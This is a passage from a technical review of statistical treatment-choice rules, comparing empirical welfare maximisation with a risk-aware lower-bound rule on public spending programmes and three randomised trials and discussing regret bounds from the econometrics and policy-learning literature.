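3. Select the split. Solve the first problem again with k equal to the critical value. The maximum is the reported lower bound.

With independent estimates, it is also possible to work out which programmes will get money. Take a split with estimate V̂, standard error s and score L = V̂ − k × s, and move a tiny share ε of the budget into a programme that has none. The estimate changes by ε × (R̂ⱼ − V̂). The money already in the split shrinks by a fraction ε, which lowers the standard error by ε × s, while the new programme's own error adds only a term in ε². The score therefore changes by

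ε × (R̂ⱼ − V̂ + k × s) = ε × (R̂ⱼ − L)

A programme gets some money whenever its estimate is above the reported bound L, however imprecise the estimate. The imprecision affects how much it gets, because the best shares are proportional to (R̂ⱼ − L) / sⱼ².

### Adult programmes

| Programme | Estimated MVPF (standard error) | Lower bound for the programme alone |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Wrap-around Services | 1.39 (1.11) | −2.14 |
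| Job training (Job Training Partnership Act) | 1.38 (0.40) | 0.11 |
| Medicaid for single adults in Oregon | 1.16 (0.04) | 1.03 |
| Paycheck Plus, a tax credit for adults without dependents | 1.00 (0.09) | 0.71 |
| WorkAdvance | 0.78 (0.28) | −0.11 |
| Housing vouchers in Chicago | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.59 |
| Income maintenance in Seattle and Denver | 0.27 (0.95) | −2.76 |
| Padua pilot | 0.18 (0.23) | −0.55 |

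EWM puts the whole budget into Holistic Wrap-around Services, whose estimated benefit per dollar of net spending is only 0.01 higher than that of job training. The lower-bound rule puts 97 per cent into Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and about 3 per cent into job training. This split has an estimated benefit of $1.17 per dollar and a lower bound of $1.04, so the government can report with 95 per cent confidence that each dollar of net spending brings at least $1.04 in benefits.

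Holistic Wrap-around Services has an estimate 0.23 higher than Medicaid's, but its standard error is 1.07 higher. At a penalty of about 3.2 standard errors, the extra imprecision lowers its bound by 3.4. The bound of −2.14 should not be taken literally, because an MVPF can be negative either when a policy harms its recipients or when a beneficial policy saves the government more than it costs. Subtracting standard errors from a ratio treats both cases as bad, even though the second is excellent.

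Job training gets 3 per cent of the budget, even though its standard error is ten times Medicaid's, because its estimate of 1.38 is well above the bound of 1.04. Moving the first 1 per cent of the budget from Medicaid to job training raises the overall estimate and slightly lowers the overall standard error, from 0.0400 to 0.0398. At 2 per cent the standard error is back to 0.0400, and beyond 3 per cent it rises too fast for the higher estimate to make up for it. Holistic Wrap-around Services gets a share for the same reason, but only about 0.4 per cent.

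The choice of Medicaid does not depend on using the 95 per cent confidence level. If the government had to fund a single programme, it would choose Medicaid for any k between 0.61 and about 25, job training for k between 0.014 and 0.61, and Holistic Wrap-around Services for k below 0.014.

The guarantee also comes with lower estimated benefits, by $22 million on a budget of $100 million, than EWM. For someone with no information beyond these estimates, job training alone has about a 71 per cent chance of being better than Medicaid, and such a person would not choose Medicaid if they were risk-neutral.

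Allowing the government to split funding between programmes lowers the guarantee on this menu. If it could fund only one programme, the critical value would be 2.49 instead of 3.19, and it could guarantee 1.06 with Medicaid instead of 1.04 with the split. Diversification helps little here because one programme's estimate is much more precise than those of its closest rivals.

### Programmes for children and young people

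The two highest estimates on the youth menu are both imprecise. Head Start, a preschool programme, has an estimate of 1.84 (0.47), and the Wisconsin Scholars Grant, which supports college students from low-income families, has an estimate of 1.43 (0.38). The other four programmes have estimates of 0.43 or less.

EWM puts all the money into Head Start, which gives a lower bound of 0.48. The lower-bound rule divides the money almost equally between Head Start and the grant. This lowers the estimate to 1.64, but it also lowers the standard error to about 0.30, so the lower bound rises to 0.76. Year Up, a training programme for young adults, gets nothing despite its small standard error of 0.03, because its estimate of 0.43 is below 0.76.

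Comparing 0.48 with 0.76 overstates the value of splitting, because 0.48 uses a critical value that covers every possible split. If the government could fund only one programme, the critical value would be 2.39 instead of 2.90. The lower-bound rule would then choose Head Start, as EWM does, and report a bound of 0.72. The option to split therefore raises the highest available bound by only 0.04.

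Either way, the government cannot promise that the benefits will cover the cost, even though both leading estimates are far above 1. Someone who had chosen Head Start before seeing any data could subtract the usual 1.645 standard errors from its estimate and promise at least 1.07.

The results also depend heavily on separating the age groups. If all 14 programmes competed for one budget, EWM would allocate everything to Head Start, while the lower-bound rule would allocate about nine tenths to Medicaid for adults and very little to programmes for children, mainly because the Medicaid estimate is so precise.

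### Modelling choices and welfare weights

Estimated returns to preschool depend on modelling choices that the standard errors don't reflect. Chernozhukov and colleagues mention forecasts of lifetime earnings and whether researchers count the value of subsidised preschool to parents. If a different choice raised Head Start's estimate to 2.5 without changing its standard error, the lower-bound rule would give it 77 per cent of the youth budget, with a lower bound of 1.17.

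Modelling errors can also affect several programmes at once. If the estimates for Head Start and the grant both relied on the same flawed earnings forecast, splitting the budget between them would offer less protection. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, an equal split would have a standard error of 0.37 instead of 0.30.

The application values a dollar of benefit equally for all recipients within each age group. A government that values recipients differently can multiply each programme's estimate and standard error by a welfare weight and run the same procedure. If it valued a dollar for the grant's students 30 per cent more than a dollar for Head Start families, the grant's figures would become 1.86 (0.49), almost the same as Head Start's. EWM would then choose the grant instead of Head Start, while the lower-bound rule would still divide the money about equally.

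### Three randomised trials

Chernozhukov and colleagues also apply the rule to three trials, in which each policy is a single treatment or a plan that assigns treatments to different kinds of people. Each menu of policies is finite and contains no splits, and the bounds have 95 per cent confidence.

| Trial and outcome | EWM's choice: estimate | Lower-bound rule's choice: estimate | Lower-bound rule's choice: bound | Control: estimate | Control: bound |
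|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haryana, measles shots | 10.23 | 9.21 | 7.80 | 6.74 | 3.05 |
| Haryana, shots per dollar | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Kenya, health spending in shillings | 890 | 587 | 366 | 299 | 137 |
| India, share of days worked | 0.904 | 0.903 | 0.858 | 0.891 | 0.841 |

**Immunisation in Haryana.** The first trial tested ways of encouraging parents in Haryana, a state in northern India, to have their children immunised. The menu of 75 policies consists of 74 combinations of incentives, text-message reminders and local ambassadors, plus a control group. The data cover 7,370 village-months. Chernozhukov and colleagues weight them by village population, and their standard errors allow for correlated outcomes among villages under the same local health centre.

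For measles shots, EWM chooses ambassadors who are trusted by villagers and good at spreading information, together with a small flat incentive and no reminders. The lower-bound rule chooses ambassadors who are good at spreading information, together with many reminders and a small incentive that rises with each visit. The estimate for this policy is 10 per cent lower than the estimate for EWM's choice, but much more precise.

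The definition of welfare affects the result more than the penalty does. A government with a fixed health budget would presumably care about shots per dollar. For that outcome, both rules choose the same policy, which has trusted ambassadors and a few reminders but no incentives, so ignoring the standard errors makes no difference.

The bound of 7.80 for measles shots is higher than the control group's estimate of 6.74, but this does not guarantee an improvement over the control policy, because the control estimate is also uncertain. The bounds imply that its standard error is 2.6 times that of the chosen policy. If the two errors are independent, the estimated gain of 2.47 is only about twice its standard error, which is too small for a lower bound covering all 74 comparisons with the control group to stay above zero. The original studies estimated gains over control, whereas Chernozhukov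 and colleagues estimate the average outcome under each policy. They also give a formula for gains, which an official who has to justify replacing current practice should use.

The choice of menu is also debatable. The trial's researchers developed a way to group similar treatments before choosing one, but Chernozhukov and colleagues keep all 75 separate for illustration. If, for example, low and high numbers of reminders work equally well, combining them gives a more precise estimate and a shorter menu, both of which raise the bound.

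**Health savings in Kenya.** Dupas and Robinson (2013) worked with members of rotating savings groups, who pay into a common pot that one member takes home each time. They assigned whole groups at random to a control condition or one of four ways to save for health:

- a metal box that the saver could open;
- the same box with the key held by a programme officer;
- a second group pot, reserved for health products;
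- an individual health account managed by the group's treasurer.

The outcome is spending on preventive health products. Chernozhukov and colleagues drop 80 people who received more than one treatment, which leaves 691 participants. They allow the treatment to depend on sex and marital status, which gives four groups and 5⁴, or 625, possible assignment rules.

EWM assigns the health pot to everyone except married women, who get the box they can open. The lower-bound rule gives that box to unmarried women and the pot to everyone else. This lowers the welfare estimate from 890 to 587 shillings but raises the lower bound from 100 to 366. The bounds imply that the standard error of the estimate is about 3.6 times as large for EWM's assignment as for the lower-bound rule's. In simulations calibrated to this trial, however, the lower-bound rule has higher regret than EWM.

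When a policy covers several groups of people, EWM can choose the best treatment for each group separately, but a risk-aware rule must consider the groups together because their standard errors combine under a square root. Suppose k is 2, so the penalty is twice the total standard error. One treatment for women would raise the total estimate by 1 and contribute a standard error of 1, while the alternative would add nothing to either. If the men's outcomes are known perfectly, the first treatment adds 2 to the penalty and the rule rejects it. If the men already contribute a standard error of 3, the same treatment raises the total standard error only to √10, which adds 0.32 to the penalty, and the rule accepts it. Less precise data about men can therefore change which treatment women get.

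The Kenyan standard errors may also be too small, because Dupas and Robinson randomised savings groups but Chernozhukov and colleagues treat individuals as independent observations. Members of a group share a treasurer, a meeting place and perhaps an attitude to saving, so their outcomes may be correlated. If each group had ten participants and the correlation between members' outcomes were 0.1, the correct standard errors would be about 38 per cent larger, and the guarantee of 366 shillings would be too high.

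**Sobriety incentives in India.** Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers who visited a study office each day. The control group got 90 rupees per visit whether or not they had been drinking. The incentive group got 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they did not. A third group started with these incentives and later chose between them and unconditional payments. Chernozhukov and colleagues look at the share of days drivers worked during the 15 days of incentives, using complete data for 222 drivers. They let the treatment depend on whether a driver was always sober at the start and whether he owned his rickshaw. This gives four groups, each of which can be assigned one of three treatments, so there are 3⁴, or 81, assignment rules.

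The two methods differ only for drivers who owned a rickshaw and were not always sober at the start. EWM gives them unconditional payments, and the lower-bound rule gives them the incentives. EWM's policy has an estimate of 0.904 and a lower bound of 0.857, compared with 0.903 and 0.858 for the lower-bound rule's policy. The standard errors are so similar that a penalty hardly changes the ranking. Unconditional payments for everyone have an estimate of 0.891, so the estimated gain from EWM's policy is only about a fifth of a day's extra work over the 15 days, and the data are too imprecise to show that there would be any gain.

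## Regret bounds with and without the penalty

In the spending data and the trials, nobody knows the policies' true welfare, so the results cannot show whether EWM or the lower-bound rule had lower regret. Theorists instead prove regret bounds, which are upper limits on a rule's regret that hold whatever the true welfare levels are. Most of the early bounds are for EWM.

### EWM with data from a trial

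*Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) is about a planner who uses data on one treatment to decide who in the population should get it. A policy is a set of people to treat, described by characteristics such as age and income. The menu contains the policies that the law and practical constraints allow. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that outcomes lie in an interval of length M and that every kind of person had a probability of at least κ of being in each arm, a condition called overlap. They also assume that the planner knows these probabilities, as in a randomised trial.

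The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v measures the size of the menu. It is the largest number of people that the menu can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. If the menu contains only policies that treat everyone below some income, v is 1, because with two people no policy treats just the richer one. If it also contains policies that treat everyone above some income, v is 2. For policies that treat people whose weighted score on d characteristics passes a threshold, v is d + 1. For a list of p policies, v is at most log₂ p, because dividing v people in every way takes 2ᵛ policies.

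Under these conditions, EWM satisfies

maximum regret ≤ C × (M/κ) × √(v/n)

where n is the sample size and C is a fixed number. The proof starts from the fact that EWM's choice has an estimate at least as high as the best policy's. Regret is therefore at most the overestimate of the chosen policy plus the underestimate of the best one, which is at most twice the largest error on the menu. Standard results in probability then limit the average size of that largest error.

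The bound halves when the sample size quadruples and doubles when v quadruples. It grows tenfold when κ falls from 0.4 to 0.04, because observations with the rarest treatment can then receive very large weights.

Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that any rule's maximum regret is at least about 0.03 × M × √(v/n) once n is at least 16v. So no rule, with or without a penalty, can make maximum regret shrink faster than 1/√n in general. But one rule's maximum regret can be ten times another's even when both shrink at the same rate. The lower bound also does not contain κ, so it does not prove that EWM handles poor overlap as well as any rule could.

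The 1/√n rate comes from difficult cases in which the treatment has almost no effect on many people. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that EWM's regret shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/3) if the ideal policy is among the candidates and the share of people whose treatment effect is within t of zero is at most proportional to t. A sample 100 times as large then cuts the regret bound by a factor of about 22, compared with 10 under the 1/√n rate.

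The menu of policies has to be limited in some way. If treatment can depend in any way on a continuous characteristic, such as exact income, and similar people can respond in unrelated ways, we can't use data about one person to predict how another will respond. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, 2016) recounts Jörg Stoye's result that tossing a coin for each person then minimises maximum regret, however large the sample.

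### Observational data

When the planner has to estimate treatment probabilities, as with hospital records, Kitagawa and Tetenov's bounds generally shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, recover the √(v/n) rate by using doubly robust scores. The remaining error in these scores depends on the product of the errors in the predicted outcomes and the treatment probabilities. If each is of order n^(−0.3), the product is of order n^(−0.6), which is small compared with ordinary sampling error. Their method also covers treatments that people chose, provided something effectively random, such as a lottery offer, influenced the choice.

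These results are asymptotic, whereas Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound for known probabilities holds at every sample size. Opocher adds that Athey and Wager's guarantee holds for one sequence of states at a time, rather than for the worst state in a fixed set.

Athey and Wager's rule has no penalty for imprecision, but its regret bound still contains the variance of the best policy's estimate, which resembles the benefit of a penalty. This is because they measure each policy's welfare relative to tossing a coin, giving each person's estimated treatment effect a plus sign if the policy treats that person and a minus sign if it does not. Changing a sign does not change a square, so the policies' variances differ only through their average gains. When those gains are small compared with the noise, all policies have nearly the same standard error, and a penalty would make little difference.

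### Penalising complicated menus

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan also propose subtracting a penalty from estimated welfare, but for a different purpose. Suppose a planner could base treatment on one characteristic, on two, or on up to twenty. Allowing more characteristics enlarges the menu of policies, so the best policy on it can be better but is harder to find. The planner's regret is the sum of an approximation error, the welfare lost by leaving better policies off the menu, and an estimation error, the regret relative to the best policy on the menu.

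Their rule finds the EWM policy on each menu, subtracts a menu-specific penalty from its estimated welfare and picks the policy with the highest result. For one penalty, the planner holds out part of the sample and chooses a policy from each menu with the rest. The penalty is the amount by which the policy's estimated welfare falls on the held-out people. Apart from a small extra term for larger menus, the rule then picks whichever policy does best on the held-out data. The online appendix to the published version, *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2021), bounds the average size of another penalty by a multiple of (M/κ) × √(v/n), using each menu's own v.

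Every policy on a given menu therefore gets the same penalty. If A and B from the example menu are both in the simplest class, this method picks A, even though A's standard error is three times B's. Penalizing complexity guards against searching too widely, but guarding against the choice of a policy with weak evidence requires a penalty on the standard error. The lower-bound rule does some of both, because it multiplies the standard error by a critical value that grows with the menu.

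Recent work has mostly extended the complexity penalty. Opocher, Fang, Xi and Xie (2025) adapted it to observational data with several treatments, and Ai, Fang and Xie (2026) adapted it to treatments that vary continuously, such as a dose. Ponomarev and Shi (2026) proved sharper bounds for observational data, and a lower bound that matches them up to constants.

### Deriving the bound for risk-aware rules

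Chernozhukov and colleagues prove a regret bound that contains the individual standard errors. Let b be the truly best policy, or the most precisely estimated one if several tie. Let w be the policy that a risk-aware rule with penalty k chooses, and let L be its score, the highest on the menu.

Since b's score cannot be higher than L,

L ≥ V̂(b) − k × s(b) = V(b) + s(b) × [Z(b) − k]

and rearranging gives

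V(b) − L ≤ s(b) × [k − Z(b)].

This limits how far the winning score can fall below the best policy's welfare. The winning score can also be above the chosen policy's own welfare, by

L − V(w) = s(w) × [Z(w) − k].

The rule chose w after seeing the data, so its error may be the largest on the menu, Z_max, and its standard error may be the largest, s_max. Hence

L − V(w) ≤ s_max × (Z_max − k)₊

where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. Adding the two inequalities cancels L:

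regret ≤ s(b) × [k − Z(b)] + s_max × (Z_max − k)₊

Everything so far holds in every sample. To get a number, suppose that Z(b) is at least −1.645, which happens in 95 per cent of samples, and that Z_max is at most the 95 per cent critical value q, which also happens in 95 per cent. Both are true in at least 90 per cent of samples, and then

regret ≤ s(b) × (1.645 + k) + s_max × (q − k)₊

Chernozhukov and colleagues use a number somewhat larger than 1.645 when several policies tie for best. The probability is slightly lower when the errors are only approximately normal. The bound still holds if the decision maker chooses k after seeing the data, because neither event involves k.

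When k is zero, the bound for EWM includes the term s_max × q, which allows for the least precise policy being chosen because its welfare is overestimated. Raising k shrinks this term, and it disappears once k reaches q, because the penalty is then at least as large as any overestimate on the menu. The only remaining risk is that b is passed over because its own score is too low, which depends only on b's standard error.

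If the best policy is current practice and its welfare is known exactly, s(b) is zero. The regret bound is then zero for any k of at least q, because the rule replaces current practice only with a policy whose lower bound is higher. The same caution can increase regret when the best policy is a new one with little evidence behind it.

The penalty does not make the regret bound shrink faster as the sample grows. If all the standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so do the bounds for both rules. Menu size affects the bounds only through the critical values. For a list of p policies, Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the 95 per cent critical value is at most √(2 log p) + 2.45. This limit is loose for a short list. With four policies it is 4.11, while the critical value for independent estimates is 2.234. For splits of a budget among J programmes, √J replaces √(2 log p).

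### A sharper version for the lower-bound rule

The lower-bound rule needs a shorter argument. When all the lower bounds hold, the chosen policy is worth at least L, so regret is at most V(b) − L. If the rule's critical value q has confidence level 1 − α, then with probability at least 1 − α − 0.05,

regret ≤ V(b) − L ≤ s(b) × (1.645 + q)

The middle quantity is the gap between the best available welfare and the number the decision maker reports, so the result also limits how pessimistic that number can be.

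With α at 5 per cent, the general bound gives the same limit with the same 90 per cent probability. At 99 per cent confidence, the critical value for the example menu is 2.806, and both arguments give a limit of 4.45 × s(b). The shorter argument guarantees this limit in 94 per cent of samples, and the general one in 90 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, the critical value is 1.943. The shorter argument then gives a limit of 3.59 × s(b) with 85 per cent probability. The general one gives a limit 0.87 higher, with 90 per cent probability.

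### The bounds on the example menu

Policy A has the largest standard error on the example menu, 3.0, and the 95 per cent critical value is 2.234. The table gives the limit that regret stays below in at least 90 per cent of samples, depending on which policy is truly best.

| Penalty k | C is best | B is best | A is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (EWM) | 7.36 | 8.35 | 11.64 |
| 1 | 4.76 | 6.35 | 11.64 |
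| 2.234 (lower-bound rule) | 1.55 | 3.88 | 11.64 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 4.65 | 13.94 |

For example, if C is best, EWM's limit is 0.4 × 1.645 + 3.0 × 2.234, or 7.36, and the lower-bound rule's is 0.4 × (1.645 + 2.234), or 1.55. The limits fall as k rises towards the critical value, unless the best policy is also the least precise. They rise as k increases beyond the critical value.

These numbers are upper limits on regret, and actual regret may be lower. If all four policies were equally good, every rule would have zero regret, but the limits would still be positive. A rule with a smaller limit does not necessarily do better, because the proof may give a looser limit for the other rule.

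For EWM, the bound is looser than necessary because the proof combines the largest error on the menu with the largest standard error, although they may belong to different policies. The proof also treats the errors in b and w as if both were at their worst in the same sample. With four independent estimates, we can avoid these shortcuts and directly calculate the smallest limit on regret that holds in 90 per cent of samples, whatever the true welfare levels.

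| Best policy | EWM | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3.9 | 0.75 |
| B | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| A | 4.5 | 9.9 |

The lower-bound rule keeps its advantage over EWM when B or C is best, though for B the advantage is much smaller than under the general bounds. When A is best, the two rules no longer tie at 11.64, and EWM's limit is less than half the lower-bound rule's. The lower-bound rule subtracts 6.7 from A's estimate but only 0.9 from C's, so it can choose C even when A is better by several units. EWM's limit hardly depends on which policy is best, because A's estimate contributes nearly all the uncertainty in every case.

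The general bound thus supports penalising imprecision if the best policy is likely to be precisely estimated, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

### The same idea in machine learning

Maurer and Pontil use a similar bound to justify penalising more variable options. They start from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits estimation error using the variance observed in the data. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1 with a sample variance of S², the true average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the sample average minus

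√(2 × S² × log(2/δ) / n) + 7 × log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With 1,000 outcomes and δ at 5 per cent, this margin is about 0.017 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.052 if it is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores the variance, gives a margin of 0.039 in both cases. Using the variance makes the margin much smaller when outcomes vary little, but somewhat larger when they vary as much as possible.

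Maurer and Pontil's sample-variance penalisation picks the option with the best average after subtracting a multiple of the standard error, √(S²/n), which makes it a risk-aware rule. Despite its name, it penalises the square root of the variance.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, apply the idea to logs of past decisions, such as records of which advertisement a website showed and whether the visitor clicked. A new policy would often have shown a different advertisement, so they reweight the logged outcomes. They penalise policies whose reweighted outcomes vary a lot, and they cap ("clip") the very large weights of very rare actions.

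Clipping, or capping the weights, makes estimates more stable but biased. Suppose an action had a 1 in 1,000 probability of being chosen, so its correct weight is 1,000, and its average outcome is 0.5. If the analyst caps weights at 20, the estimate averages 0.001 × 20 × 0.5, or 0.01, instead of 0.5. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) points out that this bias can undo the result that regret depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

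Chernozhukov and colleagues also cite *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (Foster and Syrgkanis, 2023), which uses variance penalties when the scores, like doubly robust scores, contain components that the analyst must estimate first.

### Learning when some actions were rarely tried

Jin and colleagues ask whether a planner can find a good policy when the data hardly cover some of the actions. The overlap condition behind the EWM bounds fails if some actions were too expensive to try often, or if the data come from a system that gradually stopped trying actions that seemed to do badly.

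Their setting has outcomes between 0 and 1, K possible actions and known treatment probabilities. For each policy, they compute a doubly robust estimate and subtract a margin R(π), which they choose so that every estimate is within its margin of the truth with high probability. They then pick the policy with the highest result. In machine learning this is called pessimism. When all the margins hold, the argument is short:

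V(w) ≥ V̂(w) − R(w) ≥ V̂(b) − R(b) ≥ V(b) − 2R(b)

The outer steps follow from the margins for w and b, and the middle step from the choice of w. Regret is therefore at most twice the margin of the best policy, whatever the margins of the other policies are.

The difficult part is finding margins that hold for every policy at once. Ordinary empirical Bernstein inequalities require the scores to stay within fixed limits, but a score that divides by a tiny probability can be enormous. Jin and colleagues prove a version without this requirement by comparing each policy's error with a measure of spread computed from the same data. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i had of receiving the action that the policy prescribes for that person. The measure is the largest of three quantities:

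- (1/n) × √(Σ 1/pᵢ²), adding up only over people who received the prescribed action;
- (1/n) × √(Σ 1/pᵢ), adding up over everyone;
- (1/n) × (Σ 1/pᵢ³)^(1/4), adding up over everyone, which is usually much smaller.

With 10,000 people, the middle quantity is 0.014 if the prescribed actions each had a probability of one half, and 0.1 if they each had a probability of 1 in 100. None of the three quantities is computed from the outcomes, so the margin, unlike a penalty on the estimated standard error, penalises policies for prescribing rare actions regardless of how much the outcomes of those actions vary.

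The margin is this measure multiplied by at least

10 × √(2 × [d × log(nK²) + log(16/δ)])

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The Natarajan dimension d extends the VC dimension to menus with more than two actions.

If the best policy's actions always had a probability of at least p*, regret is then, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

√(d / (p* × n))

Jin and colleagues state the corresponding EWM bound with the probability of the rarest action in place of p*. (Kitagawa and Tetenov's own theorem has 1/κ instead of 1/√κ, which makes the bound even larger.) If the best policy's actions have a probability of one half and the rarest action has a probability of 1 in 1,000, this substitution multiplies the bound by about 22. Jin and colleagues also prove that every rule has a maximum regret of at least 0.12 × √(d / (p* × n)) over all problems in which the best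 policy has this much coverage, provided n is large enough, so the rate of their method is nearly the best possible.

The constants are too large for most real studies. With two actions, d = 4, 10,000 people, probabilities of one half and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 98 and the margin about 1.4, although outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The limit on regret falls below 1 only with more than about 90,000 people. In practice, Jin and colleagues therefore choose the multiplier by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one whose policies do best on other parts of the data. In some of their simulations, a large penalty worsens the results.

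#### Data from experiments that adapt

The method also covers data from experiments that change the treatment probabilities as results come in. Thompson sampling, for example, assigns an action less often as the evidence against it grows. The observations are no longer independent, and the weights for abandoned actions can increase without limit.

Suppose the probability of the best policy's actions falls no faster than t^(−γ), where t is a person's place in the order of arrival. Jin and colleagues show that the penalised rule's regret is at most of the order of √(d / n^(1−γ)), again apart from logarithmic factors, and that no rule can achieve a better rate over all such problems. Earlier bounds for EWM have the same form, but their exponent depends on the action whose probability falls fastest. If the probability of the best actions stays constant while that of other actions falls as t^(−0.5),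 then with 10,000 people and d = 1, the formula gives 0.01 for the penalised rule and 0.1 for EWM.

This applies only when the planner knows the treatment probabilities, as an experimenter or a website's owner usually does. Jin and colleagues leave the case of unknown probabilities to future work. The usual methods for estimating these probabilities rely on the overlap condition that their approach avoids, because actions that almost never occur provide little information about how likely they were.

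#### When the best policy is the rare one

The favourable rate depends on the data covering the best policy well, and nobody can check this without knowing which policy is best. Good coverage is plausible if experienced doctors made the past decisions and mostly chose what worked, but much less plausible if the best policy is a reform that almost nobody has tried. In that case, the reform's margin is large and the bound is weak.

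Jin and colleagues show that the planner still has some protection in that case. With high probability, regret is at most

[V(b) − V(π)] + 2R(π)

for every policy π on the menu, so the planner can use whichever π makes the limit smallest. The same reasoning works for the lower-bound rule. If A is best on the example menu but B is worth only 0.5 less, comparing the chosen policy with B gives a limit of 0.5 + 3.88, or 4.38, instead of 11.64. The bound is weak only when a poorly tested policy is much better than all the well-tested ones.

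## When the penalty lowers regret and when it raises it

Regret bounds are only upper limits, but regret itself is easy to calculate with two policies. Suppose a planner can keep a status quo of known welfare or adopt a new policy whose welfare estimate is uncertain. The status quo has a standard error of zero and gets no penalty, so a risk-aware rule adopts the new policy when its estimated gain exceeds k standard errors. With only one uncertain estimate, the 95 per cent critical value is 1.645, and the lower-bound rule becomes a one-sided significance test at the 5 per cent level. EWM adopts the new policy whenever the estimated gain is positive.

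### One new policy against the status quo

Let s be the standard error of the estimated gain, and suppose the new policy is truly better or worse than the status quo by h standard errors. Expected regret is the size of the loss times the probability of the mistake:

- if the new policy is better, s × h × Φ(k − h)
- if the new policy is worse, s × h × Φ(−k − h)

Both regrets are small when h is near zero, because a wrong choice loses little welfare, and when h is large, because wrong choices are rare. Regret under EWM is highest when the policies differ by about 0.75 standard errors in either direction. EWM then chooses wrongly in 23 per cent of samples, which gives a maximum regret of 0.17 standard errors. Regret under the 5 per cent test is highest when the new policy is better by 1.45 standard errors. The test then fails to select the new policy in 58 per cent of samples, which gives a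 maximum regret of 0.84 standard errors.

| Penalty k | Level of the test | Maximum regret from wrongly rejecting | Maximum regret from wrongly adopting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (EWM) | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.31 | 0.081 | 4 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.51 | 0.033 | 15 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 102 |
| 2.326 | 1% | 1.26 | 0.0013 | about 970 |

Regret is measured here in standard errors, so with policy A's standard error of 3, the maximum would be 0.5 units of welfare for EWM and 2.5 for the 5 per cent test. Any positive k reduces the regret from wrong adoption but increases the regret from wrong rejection, which is already at least as large under EWM, so EWM has the lowest maximum regret.

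A planner might think wrong adoption is worse than wrong rejection. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, has such a planner multiply the maximum regret from wrong adoption by a weight K, then choose the rule that minimises the larger of this product and the maximum regret from wrong rejection. The best rule makes the two equal, so each penalty is optimal at one value of K, shown in the last column of the table. Opocher reports the same values, about 102 for a 5 per cent test and 970 for a 1 per cent test. Someone who defends the 5 per cent test in this way must believe that losing a year of life by adopting a bad drug is about 100 times as bad as losing it by rejecting a good one.

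Textbooks often give a much smaller factor. If the harm from a mistake does not depend on its size, a 5 per cent test is optimal when wrong adoption is 19 times as bad as wrong rejection. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, objects that this treats big and tiny errors alike. The factor rises to 102 when the size of errors is counted, because the test often rejects policies that are much better than the status quo, while the bad policies it adopts are usually only slightly worse. Tetenov adds that the usual curved welfare functions do not easily justify a 5 per cent test either.

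*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example with a form of cancer that patients survive for one year on average under the current treatment. A new treatment would either add four years or take away two thirds of a year. Under a conventional test, the chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment is 5 per cent and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is 20 per cent, so maximum regret is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 years. Swapping the two error probabilities would lower maximum regret to 0.2 years.

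*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) applies asymmetric regret to a planner who can order another study. It finds that, under the best rule, the planner orders a follow-up study when the first estimate falls between two cutoffs. A promising but imprecise result can then lead to more research instead of rejection.

Strict tests also have a defence that does not depend on the planner's attitude to uncertainty. Tetenov considers a company that knows whether its drug works and must pay for the trial. If the drug is no better than the current one, a test at level α approves it with probability α. The company then expects to lose money on the trial if α is below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. With an average trial cost of $119 million and an average profit of $802 million, this threshold is 14.9 per cent, or a k of about 1.04. For drugs in the top tenth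 by sales, it is 2.7 per cent, or a k of about 1.93. The penalty discourages companies from testing useless drugs in the hope of a lucky result. This is a good reason for a regulator to be strict, but it does not apply to a government choosing among programmes that independent researchers have already evaluated.

### Two uncertain policies

When both policies have sampling error, a risk-aware rule still amounts to a cutoff. It picks A over B when

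V̂(A) − V̂(B) > k × [s(A) − s(B)]

so the penalty has no effect if the standard errors are equal. If A and B from the example menu are the only options, the critical value is 1.955 and A's lead must exceed 3.91, while the standard error of the difference is 3.16. The lower-bound rule's maximum regret is then 1.96 if A is better and 0.07 if B is better. EWM's is 0.54 in both cases. The penalty helps if the precisely estimated policy is better and hurts if it is worse, and the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit.

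Two results from 2009, both of which Opocher reviews, also favour EWM. Hirano and Porter studied large samples where the two policies are almost equally good, so the choice is hard. They showed that no rule has a lower maximum regret in this setting than adopting the new policy whenever its estimated gain is positive. Stoye derived the exact minimax-regret rule for small trials with outcomes of success or failure. If both treatments have the same number of patients, this rule is EWM with a coin toss for ties.

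With unequal groups, Stoye's rule is not EWM, but it is not a penalty on imprecision either. It gives each treatment the score

number of patients × (success rate − ½)

and picks the higher. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover with a new treatment and 14 of 20 with the old one. The scores are 10 and 4, so the rule picks the new treatment, even though its success rate is 60 per cent compared with 70. If 40 of 100 and 6 of 20 recover, the scores are −10 and −4, and the rule picks the old treatment, with a success rate of 30 per cent compared with 40. It favours the well-tested treatment when success rates are above one half and the poorly tested one when they are below. Bayesian shrinkage towards one half would do the same if the prior were very strong, whereas a penalty would favour the well-tested treatment both times.

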